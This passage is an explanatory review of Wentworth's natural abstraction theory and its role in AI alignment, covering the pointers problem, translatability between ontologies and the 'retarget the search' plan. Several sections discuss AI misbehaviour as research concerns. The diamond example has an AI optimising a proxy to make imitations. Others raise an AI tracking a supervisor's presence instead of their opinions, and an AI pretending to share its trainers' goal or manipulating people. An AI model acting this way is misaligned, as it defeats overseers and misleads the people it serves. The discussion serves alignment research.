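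An AI that learns from people's reactions could miss that they care about events they don't see. Suppose it shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They'll rank a world low if the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, but they won't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the effects. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

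If the AI uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes, but the latents that u depends on may not exist in the AI's own, better model. For example, someone may value the happiness of ghosts, a latent with no counterpart in the world. The pointers problem is to work out which of a person's latents correspond to something in the world, or in another model, and what they correspond to. Wentworth was optimistic that the concept of a tree isn't merely a quirk of human models, because even an alien could recognise that examining one tree gives information about others.

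Demski replied that we shouldn't impose a general method of matching models from outside, because people have preferences about how to handle a mismatch. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and its user doesn't, the user has reason to distrust its plans even if it has the user's values exactly right. Demski wants the AI to learn which beliefs, and which ways of revising them, people would endorse on reflection. People have long experience of valuing things that turned out not to exist, and an AI could learn how they would want it to handle such cases.

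If Demski is right, a translation between ontologies is only part of the solution. We would also need to know when a person would want to defer to the AI's model.

### What translation could do for a goal

The translatability theorem answers part of the pointers problem. With a person as Alice and an AI as Bob, the theorem guarantees that the AI's latents determine any human concept that is a natural latent, even if the AI's latents don't resemble anything human. This requires that the person and the AI make the same predictions and that the AI's latents satisfy the mediation condition.

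A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper described how people might then learn about things they can't observe. A person and an AI first agree on the probabilities of some future observations. The AI then makes the observations and updates its latents, and the person works out the value of the human concept from those latents without seeing the observations.

The same reader pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. This is a difficulty because such things are a large part of the pointers problem. For example, two photographs of a smiling face don't show whether the smile is sincere, so the person's happiness isn't a natural latent over the photographs.

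It might come closer to being one over other variables, such as the person's behaviour in two different months. The theorem requires agreement on the probabilities of the observed variables but doesn't require anyone to have observed them.

A translation could also preserve a goal when an AI's own world model changes, just as a physicist's natural latent can carry over to later theories that make the same predictions.

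However, an AI usually changes its model because the new one makes better predictions, which violates the theorem's assumption that both models make equal predictions. The guarantee can fail even when the predictions are nearly equal, as it did for Alice and Bob with the line that may be broken. Wentworth expected this sort of updating to cause that problem. The guarantee is therefore most useful for parts of the world that the AI has little left to learn about.

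### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth described what we could do with a human concept once we had found it inside an AI. The plan, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that capable AIs contain a general search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. With good enough interpretability tools, we would

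1. identify the internal concept that corresponds to the goal we want
2. identify the search process
3. set the search process's goal to that concept.

Researchers often split alignment into choosing a goal that would be safe for a powerful AI to pursue (outer alignment) and making the trained AI pursue it (inner alignment). Retargeting would solve inner alignment, because we would write the goal in directly, but it would leave outer alignment unsolved.

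Wentworth thought we would probably have to compose the goal from the AI's concepts, because no single concept would match it. He also expected that we would have to reset the goal repeatedly during training, so that a misaligned AI didn't develop in the meantime. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He didn't think the plan was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. *Convergence of abstractions* likewise calls such a plan "far from" sufficient, though possibly a key stage in a more gradual programme.

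One critic doubted that the AIs we care about will contain such a search process. An AI that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work would be generating those plans, and changing the goal used to compare them may not help much.

Wentworth replied that the rules of thumb that guide a search often depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, is a rough guide to which way to go, and this works for any start and end point. He also argued that people can retarget themselves, citing a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderated online debates and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas.

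The critic accepted that an AI could work this way but expected real ones to be more specialised. Another commenter gave the example of a chess engine, whose stored endgame positions would be useless if we asked it to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning. Others replied that such a specialised AI wouldn't be general enough to pose the main danger.

The critic's other objection was that retargeting needs very good tools. With weaker tools, we could still have two AIs debate and let one point out that the other's activations involve making pathogens.

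Part of the plan has since become more realistic. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside a Claude model, they changed a concept the model was using to answer a question. But the swap didn't change the task of answering the question, so it doesn't show that anyone can find and replace a goal.

### A goal about diamonds

Suppose we want an AI to produce diamonds. The observed variables, X₁ and X₂, are the results of a hardness test at each end of a stone. Of the stones the AI and its users know about, 50% are glass and fail both tests, 49% are diamonds and pass both, and 1% are a cheap imitation that also passes both.

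Whether a stone is a diamond is a natural latent over the two tests, with errors of about 0.07 bits. Whether a stone passes is an exact natural latent. If people use the concept "diamond" and the AI uses "passes", then by the theorem, knowing the AI's latent leaves at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty about theirs, and the actual amount is 0.07 bits. This looks like a good translation, since 98% of the stones that pass are diamonds.

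Now suppose we ask the AI to make as many stones as possible that satisfy "passes". It will make the imitation, because that is easier to make, and none of its stones will be diamonds. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its bound is an average over the original mix of stones, which the AI has changed.

Wentworth's early theory, which focused on information that matters far away, seems prone to this failure, because a diamond's carbon lattice matters at a distance mainly through properties like hardness and shine. Wentworth answered a similar objection with the example of DNA. All trees of one species have roughly the same DNA sequence, inherited from common ancestors, so one tree's DNA gives information about another's at any distance. Biologists had a concept of this sequence well before they could read all of it.

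For the stones, we could add an X-ray measurement of the lattice to the test at each end, so that each end reveals whether the stone is glass, diamond or imitation. Any latents that explain the dependence between the two ends must then distinguish diamonds from the imitation, because either end alone is enough to identify a diamond. The table shows how much of the plan this covers.

| Step | Does the translation theorem cover it? |
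|---|---|
| The AI's latents determine which stones are diamonds | Yes, if the AI and its users agree on the probabilities and the AI's latents mediate between the two ends |
| We find the function from the AI's latents to "diamond" | No |
| The function stays accurate for new kinds of stone | Not unless the agreed probabilities cover them |
| The AI has a search process with a replaceable goal | No |
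| We choose how many diamonds to make, and at what cost to other things | No |
| The goal keeps its meaning as the AI learns more chemistry | Only if its predictions about the measurements stay the same |

Even if we had a perfect concept of diamonds, we would have to combine it with other concepts to form a goal, which describes the states of the world we want. The theorem doesn't cover how an AI's concepts combine into such descriptions.

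### Are human values natural abstractions?

In 2020, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. In December 2021, he raised it to at least 85%. These figures are his personal judgements and don't follow directly from any theorem or experiment.

He was less certain whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures, even though people who share a culture can often infer each other's. People disagree about why liberty matters and how much of it to give up for other things, but they share enough of a concept of liberty to argue about it. An AI could learn that concept without learning how anyone thinks we should settle the argument.

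His doubts about values make retargeting to "user intention" more attractive. But a user's intentions refer to diamonds, people and companies, so the AI would still need those concepts.

### Yudkowsky and alien ontologies

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth reads Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as expecting powerful AIs to have concepts that are fundamentally alien to people, at least where it matters. Wentworth thinks this expectation explains most of their disagreement about AI. When he drops the natural abstraction hypothesis and works through the consequences, he arrives at basically the same views as Yudkowsky. He gave Yudkowsky's position a probability of about 10–20%.

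Yudkowsky's reply narrowed the disagreement. He wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI, because electrons help predict the natural world. He expected less overlap between human and AI concepts about possible actions, and much less between reflective concepts, which involve a mind's own workings. Human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) are heavily reflective. Wentworth's examples, such as trees and temperature, are about the natural world, so they are weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

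To explain what failure would look like, Wentworth gave the extreme example of an AI that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. When a reader asked why such an AI couldn't work out what people mean by their words, Wentworth answered that it would have no incentive to use human concepts when its simulator makes better predictions. If we asked it to improve a company in ways we would accept, it would have its own notions of "company" and "accept", which could differ from ours in unfamiliar situations.

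Another commenter added that the problem is worst when nobody is present to approve or object. During training, the AI might learn to predict the sound waves in the room where a supervisor sits. This works as well as understanding the supervisor's opinions until the supervisor leaves and the sound waves no longer carry those opinions.

A critic of this argument replied that a language model learns from vast amounts of English, so its training strongly rewards translating well between its internal variables and English. That seems right for present language models, and the experiments with swapped words support it. The reply is less reassuring about an AI that learns mainly by acting in the world.

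The translatability theorem can't settle the dispute because it doesn't apply to the quantum simulator, whose predictions are far better than ours. A reader of the 2025 paper concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that if a superintelligence isn't much better than people at predicting some part of the world, its latents for that part must approximately determine ours. This conclusion requires the theorem to hold when predictions differ slightly, and in general it doesn't.

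AIs could also model the world in similar ways without using human concepts, and one commenter expects this of very powerful AIs. Similarity between networks is therefore not enough to refute Yudkowsky.

### Concepts that people lack

An AI may also have useful concepts that no human has. Wentworth expects people to be able to learn most of them, except when an AI has enough hardware to use concepts that can't fit in a human brain. Concepts that do fit may still be hard to learn. Someone from 200 years ago could presumably have learned quantum mechanics, but only with a great deal of teaching.

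The translatability theorem doesn't help here, because it guarantees a translation only from the AI's latents to human concepts. This may be enough to give an AI a goal in human terms, but not to check its plans, which may depend on concepts that we can't express.

### Do we need the theory for this?

A proof that a translation exists doesn't give us the translation, and finding it may take more computation than anyone has. A commenter on the 2023 review argued that the theory should draw on learning theory, which studies how much data and computation it takes to learn a given rule. Interpretability researchers already find some concepts without any theorem, as in the experiments with swapped words. The theory would be most useful for judging whether such a concept is the right one and whether it will stay accurate in new situations.

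Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the link between abstractions and alignment was plausible, and agreed that alignment would be much easier if AIs shared our concepts. They were less convinced that Wentworth's theory was the best way to find out whether AIs do, since interpretability research was already making progress on the question. They also doubted that we need a theory of abstraction before we can define agents and values, just as people can do a lot of useful probability without the measure theory that makes it rigorous. The theory was built for physical concepts like "tree", and terms like "agency" and "modularity" seemed to them closer to mathematical concepts.

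Wentworth replied that people would see the need for a theory of abstraction only after trying and failing to define agency themselves. He didn't expect the case to be clear to outsiders yet. His reply gives others little reason to share his view, though it may accurately describe how he came to it.

Wentworth and the reviewers also disagreed about interpretability. He thought researchers were good at describing a network's computations but not at establishing what its variables correspond to in the world. The reviewers answered that we usually understand a network's inputs, so tracing how it transforms them lets us test guesses about what its variables mean. Wentworth pointed out that we already have every network's complete circuit and inputs but still can't interpret most of the network. The reviewers' method had worked for small circuits, such as those that detect edges in images, but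 not for the later layers. One reviewer agreed about the later layers but was unsure how Wentworth would use a theory of abstraction to do better.

By 2025, Wentworth was discouraging people from applying the theory directly to language models, the most obvious application. In the discussion of that year's paper on natural latents, he wrote that anyone trying to do so was probably deeply confused about abstraction, language and agency. He and Lorell wanted to work out the core of a theory of agency before putting it into practice, possibly with AI speeding up the research.

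Demski is more open to early applications. In *Condensation* (November 2025), he called both of his proposed uses potentially promising but doubted that condensation is a general theory of interpretability. Eisenstat's 2026 research directions are mostly mathematical, aimed at weaker conditions and harder test cases. Eisenstat thinks concepts are intersubjective. If so, part of alignment would be making sure that a person and an AI start from suitable shared variables.

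### Shared concepts without shared goals

An AI could understand human values perfectly without caring about them, and it might use that understanding to manipulate people. For this reason, one suggestion is to instead restrict an AI's ontology to fundamental physics, so that it can't easily model human psychology.

Good concepts could also help an AI deceive its trainers. An AI that only pretends to share their goal has to know what the goal is, which is easier to learn if the goal is a natural abstraction. In reply, a commenter argued that training can also instil such a goal more easily, so the AI is more likely to end up really pursuing it. Natural latents and condensation concern what a learner represents rather than what it pursues, so they don't favour either argument.

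Wentworth would answer by retargeting the search, so that the AI's goal no longer depends on which goal training produced. His plan therefore relies heavily on its assumption about search, which neither theory of concepts supports.
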